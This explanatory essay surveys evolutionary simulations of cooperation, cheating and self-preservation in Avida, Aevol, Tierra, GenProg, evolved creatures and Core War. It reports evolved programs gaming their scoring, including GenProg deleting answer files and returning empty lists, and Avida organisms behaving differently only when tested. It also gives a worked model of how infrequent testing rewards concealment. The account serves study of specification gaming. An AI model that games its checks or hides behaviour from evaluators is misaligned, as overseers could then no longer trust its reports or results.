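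One of the new instructions let an organism give to a neighbouring parent or offspring, and another let it give to a neighbour chosen at random. A dummy instruction that did nothing showed how often programs would use an instruction by chance. Giving to kin rose to nearly 100 uses per organism, the maximum the researchers allowed. This count overstates the help given, because it included attempts made when no relative was in a neighbouring position, and the organism then gave up nothing. When the kin instruction was unavailable, organisms used random giving less often than the dummy, so selection was working against it.

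The failure of random giving is a little surprising. Offspring land in or next to their parents' cells, so neighbours are often related. The benefit is ten times the cost, so under Hamilton's rule a relatedness just over 0.1 should be enough for giving to evolve. A likely explanation is that neighbours also compete for the same cells. A neighbour that receives help reproduces sooner, and its offspring may overwrite the donor or the donor's relatives.

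Clune and colleagues next added an instruction that let organisms donate to any neighbour, related or not, whose program was at least about 85% the same as their own. Roughly a third of the donations to kin had gone to organisms less similar than that. Organisms now used the similarity instruction about 90 times each and the kin instruction fewer than ten times. They had favoured family because kinship was the best available guide to shared genes, and they largely stopped when the designers supplied a better one.

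The researchers expected a *green beard* to do even better than giving based on similarity. The name comes from a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. In Avida, the equivalent instruction gave only to neighbours that carried the same instruction and had used it at least once, so it never helped an organism without the gene. It still did worse than giving based on similarity. An organism could qualify by giving once and then receive from others that gave far more, so selection did not raise the amount that organisms gave. Green beards did better than similarity when only organisms that gave 100 times qualified, or when each level of giving had its own beard colour. The initial failure contradicted what the researchers expected from theory, which is some evidence that experiments like these can produce more than their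 designers put in.

Cheats are a more serious threat when helping is fatal. Goings and colleagues studied this in Avida in 2004, with organisms that died to benefit their kin and cheats that took the benefit without dying. *Suicidal selection*, a later Avida study of programmed cell death in single-celled organisms, explains why it matters how broadly the designer defines kin. If organisms with many genetic differences count as kin, cheats without the gene for self-sacrifice benefit from the deaths of those that have it. If only organisms with very few differences count, mutants that do carry the gene are excluded, including those with useful improvements, and they fail to spread.

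### Secretion genes that overlapped with vital ones

In Aevol, another platform for digital organisms that imitates bacterial genetics more closely than Avida does, some helpful genes survived among cheats because of where they lay in the genome. An Aevol genome is a double-stranded string of zeros and ones, so two genes can occupy the same stretch if the program reads them from different starting points or from opposite strands. Metabolic genes help the organism that carries them. Secretion genes make the organism release a substance that spreads to its neighbours and benefits any organism it reaches, but producing it lowers the organism's own fitness.

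Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013), in *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, bred fifty strong secretors by rewarding secretion directly, as if it were part of metabolism. They then removed the reward and made secretion reduce the secretor's fitness. Secretion dropped steeply in all the populations, but the descendants of some ancestors stopped secreting altogether, while those of others kept secreting a little. Runs from the same ancestor tended to end up alike, and how much the ancestor had secreted did not explain the difference.

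The positions of the genes helped explain why secretion persisted. The secretion genes that survived were much more likely than the original ones to overlap with a metabolic gene, or to share the signals that mark where reading starts and stops. A mutation that disabled such a gene was therefore more likely to damage metabolism too. Organisms with that mutation often lost more than they gained by not secreting, so they left fewer descendants and the secretors remained. Frénoy and colleagues confirmed this by making large numbers of mutants and finding that ancestors resisted cheats better if fewer of their mutations reduced secretion without harming metabolism.

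So a tendency can persist after the designer stops rewarding it, if it has become linked to something the organism needs. Secretion still benefited the neighbours, though, many of which were probably relatives, and that may have helped to preserve it.

Another set of runs started from an ancestor that secreted nothing. When secretion carried a large fitness penalty, the secretion genes that evolved were linked to metabolic genes more often than metabolic genes were linked to one another. This difference did not appear when the penalty was small. Selection therefore seems to have favoured the linkage itself when cooperation most needed protection.

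*Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* disputes how far this generalises, because the links between genes can evolve too. In its simulations, linking cooperation to a trait that benefits the individual did not favour cooperation if mutation could break the link. Overlapping genes in Aevol could presumably separate as well, for example if a mutation duplicated the stretch containing them and each copy then lost a different gene. The overlap probably delays the loss of cooperation rather than preventing it, but in these experiments the delay lasted thousands of generations. Genetic engineers can use such a delay to keep cells from losing inserted genes, and Frénoy and others published work on engineered overlaps in living organisms in 2021.

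### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders also practise designed selection, and they can score either the individual bird or the group. The choice matters because hens that share a cage may injure and eat one another, so a hen may score well individually partly because she harms the others. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* warns that conventional selection against mortality can make the problem worse, because it ignores each bird's effect on its cage-mates.

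In an experiment published in 1996, William Muir kept hens with the same father together in cages of nine and selected or rejected whole families based on the cage's performance. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. By then the selected hens were dying at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone, which had no cage-mates to attack them.

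The unselected hens were all in single cages rather than shared ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from selection and how much from any change in conditions over the four generations. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a more direct comparison in Japanese quail. Breeders selected two lines for body weight while restricting access to food. In one line they counted only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and in the other they also counted its effect on its companions. After 23 rounds, the line selected for both effects was gaining about half a gram per hatch. The other line had not gained weight, and its mortality had risen by about 0.3 deaths per hatch. Both estimates are only about twice their stated margins of uncertainty, but they point the same way as the results from Muir's hens.

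Muir's design also combined kinship and group scoring, which the robot experiments had separated. Hens with the same father have a relatedness of at least 0.25, so both favoured restraint. But group scoring can work without kinship. *The prospects of selection* also describes an experiment on flour beetles in which randomly formed groups responded to group selection for larger or smaller populations, while selection on individuals had no effect.

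The hens may have become less aggressive, or better at avoiding or surviving attacks. Either change would have lowered the death rate, so it would take observations of pecking to show that selecting hens by cage had bred gentler birds.

### Motives that these experiments left out

None of the robots or digital organisms had a chance to evolve anything like gratitude or resentment. Waibel's robots had no memory and shared equally with all seven groupmates, so they could not reward a generous partner or refuse to share with a stingy one.

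Some of the green beards in Avida gave only to organisms that were themselves generous, which looks closer to reputation. But the software identified generous organisms by running each newborn program in a separate test environment before placing it in the population, rather than by tracking its conduct towards others. A human reputation can be wrong because it depends on what other people see and repeat. Clune's organisms could not gain or lose anything by how they appeared, so selection could not favour a concern with appearances.

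Keeping relatives together may not help reciprocity evolve either. *Kin selection may inhibit the evolution of reciprocation* (2003) describes a simulation that allowed for both kin selection and reciprocity. Individuals stayed near their relatives and played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. As the title indicates, kinship may hinder reciprocity. One plausible reason is that helping every neighbour is already worthwhile when most of them are relatives, which leaves little to gain from tracking who returns the favour.

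## Creatures and programs that passed the test without doing the task

In the food-sharing experiments, the researchers could directly count the behaviour they were studying. But an experimenter who wants a creature to walk or a program to work correctly has to find a number that stands in for the task. If another behaviour raises that number more easily, selection usually favours that behaviour.

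Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of such cases through the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. They chose the anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection, which leaves out runs that went as planned, and most come without a control group or a count of how many runs ended the same way. The anecdotes therefore show what can evolve but not how often it does. Such failures may be more common than published work suggests, because researchers usually correct a faulty score and publish only the final version of an experiment. Lehman and colleagues believe that a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select is probably the field's most common surprise, but they leave a survey to future work.

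In many of the stories, the experimenter changed the rules after the surprising result and ran the experiment again, which gives a rough idea of whether the tendency depended on the selection pressure.

### Bodies that scored by falling over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the networks that moved their joints. To get them to walk, he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

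Taller creatures could score higher just by falling over. When a rigid pole of height *h* falls and its foot stays in place, the middle of the pole moves sideways by *h*/2. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of *h*/20 per second, so a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Any mutation that adds height therefore helps at once, even if the creature cannot move its joints, whereas a leg may not help until several joints move in the right order.

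Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he began to measure, so that tall creatures could no longer gain by falling over. His creatures then evolved many other ways of moving. He kept some of the failures and describes them in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* as outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped, but correcting his test once did not stop some creatures from scoring well without jumping. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as much as before. They had a few large blocks on top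 of a long thin pole, and they began by kicking their foot off the ground and falling head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

These results don't show a drive to cheat. A tower that stands still isn't avoiding jumping any more than a rock is, and its high score came from its shape alone. The cases fit the view that selection breeds whatever the selector rewards, if "rewards" means whatever raises the score, regardless of what the experimenter intended. Protein breeders, who also select for a measurable stand-in for the property they want, have the rule "you get what you select for".

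A shortcut can also look like an ability. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that could change their connections during life, and tested whether they could learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers reassigned the poisons every generation so that a network could not inherit the answer. But they always alternated food and poison, and networks evolved that ate the right items while ignoring nearly everything about them. These networks refused the next item after eating food and ate the next item after meeting poison. Judged only by their correct choices, they seemed to have learned which foods were safe. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order.

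### Repairs that satisfied the tests

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, is a clearer case because it scores programs only by the written tests they pass. It starts with a broken program and makes variants by deleting, copying and moving pieces of code. Variants that pass more tests have more offspring, and the search ends when one passes them all.

GenProg's developers ran into a weakness in judging repairs by tests early on. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes a web server with a security hole in the code that handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. The team had written five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST requests altogether. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

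Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program to repair and tested whether the output was in order. The evolved version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another project, the tests limited how much processor time a program could use, to catch infinite loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which kept them within the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A third repair made the program crash every time. The tests recorded the crash as a pass because two pieces of testing software used different conventions for reporting errors.

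These failures all happen because a person who writes a test for human programmers assumes they will try to make the program work, and so leaves out requirements that nobody would think of violating. Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test.

In the most famous GenProg story, the system compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring software gave every program full marks.

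The scoring made this unlikely to start a drive to sabotage tests. A program that makes everyone's score perfect gains no lead over the others, so selection does not favour its descendants. Deleting the files was closer to the secretions in Aevol, which burdened the producer but benefited every neighbour, than to a trick that lets one individual win. The deletion could have spread only if it had helped the deleter more than its rivals, for example if programs tested earlier had kept their low scores. The story does show that a single mutant can disable selection for a whole population.

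*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs. But a GenProg repair counts as successful when it passes the tests, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 55 repaired programs did what their users needed.

Removing a function is sometimes harmless. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back at a repair that GenProg made to OpenLDAP, a directory server that attackers could bring down by sending very large request tags. GenProg deleted the loop that checked those tags. This limited the tags to 127, but the software defined only 30, so the limit made no practical difference. Another repair closed a security hole in a web server by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. When the team replayed 12,000 past requests, the share that came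 back changed was not statistically different from zero. Whether a shortcut counts as a failure depends on what people use the program for, which the tests cover only in part.

### Errors in the simulated world

In other stories the score measured what the experimenter wanted, but the simulated world allowed things that should have been impossible. An early version of Sims's simulator, which calculated movement in small time steps, made errors when body parts moved fast. Some of his swimmers evolved to twitch small parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

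Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures shrank to just a few cells, which made the time steps so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the software detected the contact. The software then pushed the creatures upwards, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size and changed how the software calculated time steps and ground contact.

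In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, often won by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The network's play reliably caused these crashes, but it could not have represented them as a goal because it received only the position on the board and had no information about its opponents' memory.

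An individual in a simulated world cannot tell an error in the simulation from a law of nature, and selection acts on both in the same way. The ground that threw Cheney's creatures upwards was as much a part of their physical environment as gravity was.

### The player that kept dying

One of these cases bears directly on self-preservation. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play eight Atari video games. They began each run with one network of about 1.7 million connection strengths and made 798 altered copies by adding random noise. Each copy played one game. They then blended the 50 highest-scoring copies into a new network, giving the best copies the most weight, and repeated the process.

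In Q\*bert, a character hops between platforms while enemies chase it. The researchers let each game continue after the character died, so that strategies spanning several lives could evolve. One evolved player collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too, which earned points, and the player repeated this over and over.

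The published accounts disagree about why the deaths did no harm. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player lost a life each time, but killing the enemy brought enough points to earn a new one. Lehman and colleagues report that the game had a known bug and did not count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the later account may be a correction, although it isn't presented as one. Either way, the player could keep scoring until the time limit.

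The character could also die without selection eliminating the network that controlled it. Selection kept or discarded networks according to their total points, so a life mattered only for the points it made possible. If the first death had ended the game, a player that jumped off would have earned no more points, and the habit would probably not have evolved. The researchers did not test this.

The result counts against the idea that selection automatically produces an aversion to dying. Selection may still favour whatever keeps earning points, but even this did not happen reliably. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs led to players that dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen, although living longer would presumably have earned them more points. This easy strategy scored much better than random play, and small changes to it did not produce a player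 that monitored its oxygen. In Alien, a player evolved to pick up an item that made it invincible and then wait where new enemies appeared, but it could not detect when the protection ended.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their method only three times on each game at these settings, and the three Q\*bert runs ended with average scores of about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100. The highest average came from a second oddity, in which the player finished the first level and hopped around seemingly at random, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. But the same network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, so almost the whole average came from the other eight. Because there were so few runs and the results were so unstable, the Q\*bert player is best treated as proof that repeated self-destruction can evolve, but not as evidence that it usually would.

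### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Experimenters can also select by removing what they don't want. Charles Ofria tried this in a study of high mutation rates using Avida, a platform he helped develop, on which digital organisms had evolved to help their relatives. He wanted to study robustness against harmful mutations separately from the extra speed that organisms gain by performing tasks, so he had to stop them from getting faster.

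He programmed the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, run the mutant alone in a test environment, and measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and returned the others to the population. This should have kept copying speeds from rising. They stayed level at first but then began to climb.

Ofria eventually found the reason. Avida organisms receive numbers as inputs for their tasks, and the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they appeared harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

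He next gave the test environment random inputs, drawn the same way as in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards.

A simple model shows why this pays. Suppose that an organism performs a task with probability *p*, that the test catches it whenever it does so, and that performing the task doubles its number of offspring. It passes the test with probability 1 − *p*. Its unmutated descendants face no further test, and in each generation their number grows by a factor of 1 + *p* compared with organisms that never perform the task. After *n* generations, its expected number of descendants, relative to theirs, is

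(1 − *p*) × (1 + *p*)ⁿ

| How often it performs the task (*p*) | After 1 generation | After 3 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.94 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 1.7 | 28.8 |
| Three quarters of the time | 0.44 | 1.3 | 67.3 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Organisms that always perform the task never pass the test. Those that perform it half the time lose half their number at the test but more than recover the loss within three generations. The best probability of performing the task, *p*, is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of generations between tests. This is 0 if every generation is tested, 0.5 if *n* is 3, and about 0.82 if *n* is 10. In this model, then, infrequent testing favours organisms that perform the task more often, despite their greater risk of failing the test. Real Avida organisms could perform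 several tasks and mutated at irregular intervals, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but do not describe Ofria's populations.

His third solution worked. He tracked how fast organisms copied themselves along each line of descent in the normal environment, and deleted any that would have outpaced their ancestors. Organisms no longer faced a separate test in which they could behave differently.

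The case shows that removing organisms with a trait can select for concealing it if the trait remains advantageous outside the test. Some mutations must also make the trait appear less often inside the test than outside, or at least not in every test. Ofria's first two filters deleted many fast organisms but missed those whose speed did not show in the test, and these multiplied. His third filter removed the difference between the test and the outside setting, so concealment no longer helped.

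Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms to prey that plays dead in front of a predator. The comparison fits the behaviour, but the organisms "recognised" the test only in the sense that they ran differently when they received certain numbers. Nothing suggests that they represented a tester or their own deletion. Like the robots that kept their lamps off at the food, they could conceal something without knowing that anyone was looking.

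The evidence is Ofria's own account, which includes no run counts or genome analysis. It is still stronger than most of the anecdotes, because he changed the filter twice and each time the organisms' behaviour changed in a way that the new filter explains.

### Why mutation rates fell too low

A controlled experiment supports another of the collection's claims, that evolution may reduce the variation its own progress depends on. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, first looked for the mutation rate that produced the most progress in Avida. In each run, they filled the world with 3,600 identical organisms, each with a genome of 100 instructions, and let them evolve at a fixed rate for about 15,000 generations. They tested 15 rates with 50 runs each, and the best was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation.

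They then allowed each organism's mutation rate to change and be inherited. Some populations started above the best rate and others far below it, but both groups ended up with rates far too low. The populations that started too high passed through the best rate on the way down. The researchers measured fitness as expected growth rate compared with the original ancestor, in powers of ten. Populations kept at the best rate reached an average of 14.45, while those with evolving rates reached only 4.61 if they started high and 1.23 if they started low.

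To find out why, the researchers put two kinds of organism into direct competition, identical except that one mutated at the best rate and the other never mutated. The non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so frequent mutation immediately produces damaged offspring. Improvements are rare and come later, and the lineage may die out before it benefits from them.

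This mechanism does not require a badly written score or an error in the simulator. It is the closest thing in these cases to a general pull towards self-preservation, although it does not preserve an individual's life. The organisms that spread were those whose offspring resembled them most closely. They did not avoid being overwritten, and a goal of staying the same would not have helped them. The experiment shows an inherited tendency to copy accurately, which is weaker than a drive to resist change.

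Lehman and colleagues also describe a less direct way to the same result. Programs that evolve through mutation and crossover often fill up with code that does nothing. If a program has 10 lines and all of them matter, a random change to one line always hits one that matters. If it also has 90 lines of junk, the chance is one in ten. The longer program is no better at its task, but more of its offspring work as well as it does. Over the generations the programs become large, slow to run and hard to improve.

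The collection overstates the Avida result, however, when it reports that evolution turned mutation off. The rates fell far below the best value but not to zero, and they did not fall too low under all conditions. Clune and colleagues suspected that the rates fell too low because reaching a better design in Avida often requires several changes that are harmful until all are in place. Biologists picture this as a valley between two peaks of fitness. The researchers built a simplified world in which they could set the valley's width. Populations evolved mutation rates close to the best when there was no valley or a narrow one, but the rates again fell far too low when the valley was wide.

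In another test, the researchers let organisms with the best mutation rate for a wide valley, 0.24 mutations per genome, compete for 300 generations with organisms that mutated a quarter as often. When both kinds started on the lower peak, the slow mutators took over in 24 of 250 runs. When the researchers removed the wait for an improvement by placing a single fast mutator on the far side of the valley at the start, the slow mutators never took over. The fast mutators won most of these contests even with the wait, but the longer experiments changed the environment every 300 generations, which gave slow mutators repeated chances to take over. Each fall in the mutation rate also made the next improvement take longer, which favoured a further fall.

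Other simulations confirm that selection can also favor more mutation. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes work by Earl and Deem on simulated proteins, in which larger genetic changes became dominant when the environment shifted faster or further. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that, in theory, a well-adapted population in a constant environment has little to gain from new variants, while a poorly adapted one may benefit from more mutation. But changing the environment does not reliably keep mutation rates high enough. When Clune and colleagues varied which tasks earned a reward in the standard Avida world, the rates still evolved to be too low.

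## Tierra, where programs were selected only for copying themselves

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990, before Avida existed. It had no rewarded tasks and no formula for scoring programs. Ray wrote one program that could only copy itself, put it into an empty block of computer memory and let its descendants compete for space and processor time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that selection by a fitness function could never be as creative as natural selection, because freely evolving organisms would find ways of exploiting one another that no designer would think of. The first exploiters typically appeared within a few million executed instructions, which took his laptop less than an hour.

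### The rules of the world

The memory held about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupied its own block and had its own simulated processor. A program could write only to blocks it owned, but it could read and run its neighbours' instructions. To reproduce, a program requested a second block, copied itself there and split the copy off as an independent offspring.

The processors took turns running. Ray could give every program a turn of the same length, which favoured short programs because they had less to copy, or make each turn proportional to the program's size. He also made copying unreliable. The system flipped a bit once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, flipped other bits at random anywhere in memory, and occasionally made an instruction give a slightly wrong result.

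When programs filled about 80% of the memory, the system began to kill them, starting at the front of a queue that newborn programs joined at the back. A program generally moved one place forward when it caused an error, and one place back when it successfully executed either of two difficult instructions. Old and faulty programs therefore tended to die first. The system freed a dead program's memory but did not erase its code.

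Most machine code jumps to a numbered address. In Tierra, a jump carried a short pattern such as 0001, and the system looked for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind when their surfaces fit. The search usually covered 200 to 400 instructions, enough to extend beyond the program itself into several neighbouring programs.

The ancestor, which Ray wrote by hand, was 80 instructions long. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and requested that much memory. It then called its copying routine, which was marked by its own pattern. Its descendants filled the memory with about 375 programs.

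### Why losing the copying code paid

A single flipped bit could produce a parasite. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation changed the 1100 to 1110, the program identified the start of the copying routine as its own end. It then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine.

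Such a program could not reproduce alone in the memory. But it still called the missing routine, and the search for the pattern continued into the neighbours' blocks. If the search found an ancestor within range, the parasite's processor ran the ancestor's copying code and copied the parasite.

Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the ancestor executed ten instructions for each one it copied, and 813 in total for every copy of itself after the first. Copying its 80 instructions therefore took 800, and everything else took 13. A parasite had 35 fewer instructions to copy, so it executed 350 fewer per copy, a saving of about 43%, if everything else took as long as before.

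| | Ancestor | Parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 80 | 45 |
| Instructions executed per copy | 813 | about 463 |
| Copies per 10,000 instructions executed | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Turns per copy, if a turn is as long as the program | 10.2 | 10.3 |

The parasite could copy itself about 76% faster than its host when all programs got equal turns, but when turns were proportional to program length, it lost as much time as it saved. Ray found that small parasites proliferated when the rules favoured small programs, so their success depended on a setting he had chosen.

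The parasites' success also depended on how common they were. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within range. Their failed calls counted as errors, which moved the parasites towards the front of the queue for deletion. Once they had died off, the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

### Captured processors, groups and cheats

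Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, though it could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. He did not explain how the resistance worked. In some runs, a parasite of 51 instructions later invaded the resistant hosts. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions replacing one old one. Ray tested 14 other programs of the same length and none could invade, so length alone did not explain its success.

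Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, evolved to exploit the parasites. One was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. The ancestor's copying routine ended by returning control to whatever had called it, so a parasite got its processor back. The hyper-parasite's routine jumped to its own reproductive loop instead, and the hyper-parasite measured itself again after every copy. Once a parasite's processor had passed through this code, it held the hyper-parasite's location and length and went on copying the hyper-parasite, and the parasites died out. Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, describes one hyper-parasite making two offspring at once, the first with its own processor and the second with the parasite's.

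The next programs to take over had 61 instructions and could copy themselves only next to others of their kind. To start measuring itself again, such a program jumped to a pattern at the end of its code instead of the beginning. This worked only if a similar program lay just before it in memory. The jump then landed at the end of that neighbour's code, and execution ran on into the start of the program that had jumped.

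Ray attributed this "sociality" to the close genetic relationship among programs once the parasites had gone. That explanation is doubtful, because a population in which all programs are alike does not have a high *r*. Hamilton's rule may hardly be needed anyway, since catching a jump seems to have done the neighbour almost no harm. Ray's other explanation is more convincing. The social programs were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their patterns had shrunk from four instructions to three. Three zeros or ones give only eight patterns, and sharing a neighbour's tail let the programs use some of them twice.

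Sharing also let some programs cheat. A 27-instruction program between two social programs intercepted the jump from one to the other. It loaded its own location and length into the jumping program's processor and then returned control, so the social program copied the cheat.

The whole succession took about a billion executed instructions. It produced a kind of cooperation, but no program that gave up its own reproduction to help another.

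### What the programs took

Judged by their behaviour, these programs had lasting tendencies to use other programs' code or processor time, though the harm varied. Parasites used their hosts' copying code without depriving them of it, so they harmed the hosts only by competing for memory and processor time. Hyper-parasites and cheats took processor time from the programs they exploited, which was then spent copying other programs.

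A different run, which lasted fifteen billion instructions, gave each program processor time in proportion to the size of its memory block. This removed the advantage of being short, but it rewarded programs for requesting memory they did not need. One program that evolved had only 36 instructions, but it doubled its measured length before requesting memory, so it received a block of 72 and twice as much of the shared processor time.

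None of these programs learned, so none had an internal reward. There is also no sign that any of them represented a goal. The parasite called the copying routine the same way the ancestor did, and the call reached a neighbour's routine only because the parasite had none of its own. The hyper-parasite measured itself after every copy, whether or not a parasite was there. Neither needed to detect another program, and the hyper-parasite could live alone.

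Most of this exploitation depended on Ray's decision to let programs run each other's code. Avida gives each organism a private memory, as Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) note in *Digital Red Queen*, so a program that lost its copying code there would ordinarily have no neighbour's code to run. This dependence is inferred from how the parasites worked, since Ray reported no run in which he made neighbours' code unreadable.

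### What the death queue rewarded

It is much harder to find programs that guarded their own existence in Tierra, where there was little to guard against. Ray had protected each program's block of memory from being overwritten, because programs in similar worlds destroyed one another on contact. Unlike a robot with a battery, a program also did not have to find energy, because it got a turn to run whatever it did.

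That left the queue, where a program could last longer by avoiding errors and by succeeding at the two difficult instructions, probably the ones for requesting memory and splitting off an offspring. A program that copied itself well did both anyway, so selection for copying would have lengthened lives without any separate tendency to survive. A program that gave up copies to stay in memory longer would be evidence of such a tendency, but Ray describes no such program.

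The shortest self-copying program that Ray found did the opposite, in a small way. It was 22 instructions long and executed only 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. One of its first steps was to try to split off an offspring that did not yet exist. The attempt failed, which counted as an error and could move the program one place closer to death in a queue of hundreds. Starting this way let it use the same few instructions to measure itself and to reproduce, which probably helped to keep it short. Selection favoured this program even though the ancestor did not make the same error, and Ray's records show that it made up as much as 12% of the population.

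Selection did not protect whole communities either. Two died out after long runs in which genomes grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Longer genomes collected more errors each time they were copied, until the last programs produced only sterile offspring. Competition between individual programs does not prevent this, because a program gains no descendants by keeping the community's error rate down.

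### Copiers that nobody wrote

Ray supplied the first self-copying program, whereas *Computational Life* started without one. Besides the grid, its researchers ran a mixture of 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions. In each round they joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program and separated them again. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs, and in roughly as many when the researchers switched off mutation.

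Unlike Tierra, this world did not protect memory. A copier reproduced by overwriting its partner, and could be overwritten itself. When the researchers added one hand-written copier to a random mixture, copiers had taken over after 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Half the time the partner's code came first in the pair and could destroy the copier before the copier ran.

Some copiers did evolve a way to protect the copying process. In a version with one long memory and a different language, execution began at random points, and starting in the middle of a copier usually caused an error. The copiers that spread tended to have a long stretch of useless code before a short working part. The researchers suggest that this padding made a bad start less likely but also reduced the number of copies. Selection kept the padding only as far as it helped copying.

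Programs in worlds of this kind don't always destroy their partners. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) reports self-copying programs that settled on non-destructive strategies, even when they had to earn energy by solving tasks together.

*Computational Life* concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same people, tested this by checking individual programs for the ability to copy. The interacting mixture went through an average of 5 million programs before the first copier appeared, while drawing programs at random took 29 million. When about half of the bytes were drawn from the instructions and one other useful value, random drawing took only 94,000. Keeping the old programs and changing just one byte in 200 per round, with the new bytes drawn in this way, took 1.9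 million, still fewer than the interacting mixture needed. Copiers could therefore arise without interaction, and needed it only to take over.

Overwriting other programs therefore probably doesn't take a long arms race to evolve. A copier found by chance already does it, because it copies itself by writing over others.

The programming language can affect whether copiers appear at all. *Computational Life* also tried a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes. Copiers often spread when the researchers added them, but none arose on its own in billions of executions.

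### Programs scored on staying alive

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share a memory of typically 8,000 cells and can overwrite one another. A warrior dies when all of its threads, the separate points at which its code is running, have hit an instruction that stops them. The aim is survival, and the last warrior running wins.

Kumar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write warriors and then alter them to improve their performance. In each round, they evolved a warrior to do well against the winners of earlier rounds. Unlike Tierra, this system had a fitness function. In a battle between *N* warriors lasting *T* steps, the warriors still alive at each step shared *N*/*T* points equally.

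Suppose two warriors fight and one kills the other halfway through. They split 1 point for the first half, getting 0.5 each, and the survivor gets the full point for the second half, finishing with 1.5. If both had survived to the end, each would have had 1. The formula therefore rewards both staying alive and eliminating rivals.

The warriors became more robust over the rounds. On average, later ones beat or tied a larger share of 317 human-written warriors that they had not faced during evolution, and one of the best beat or tied about 85%. Warriors that ran many threads tended to score highest, and an opponent had to stop every thread to kill them. Their higher scores are evidence that running many threads helped, but their presence alone is not, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately preserved warriors with both few and many threads. The average scores also combine battles against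 different opponents, and the researchers treat them only as a rough guide.

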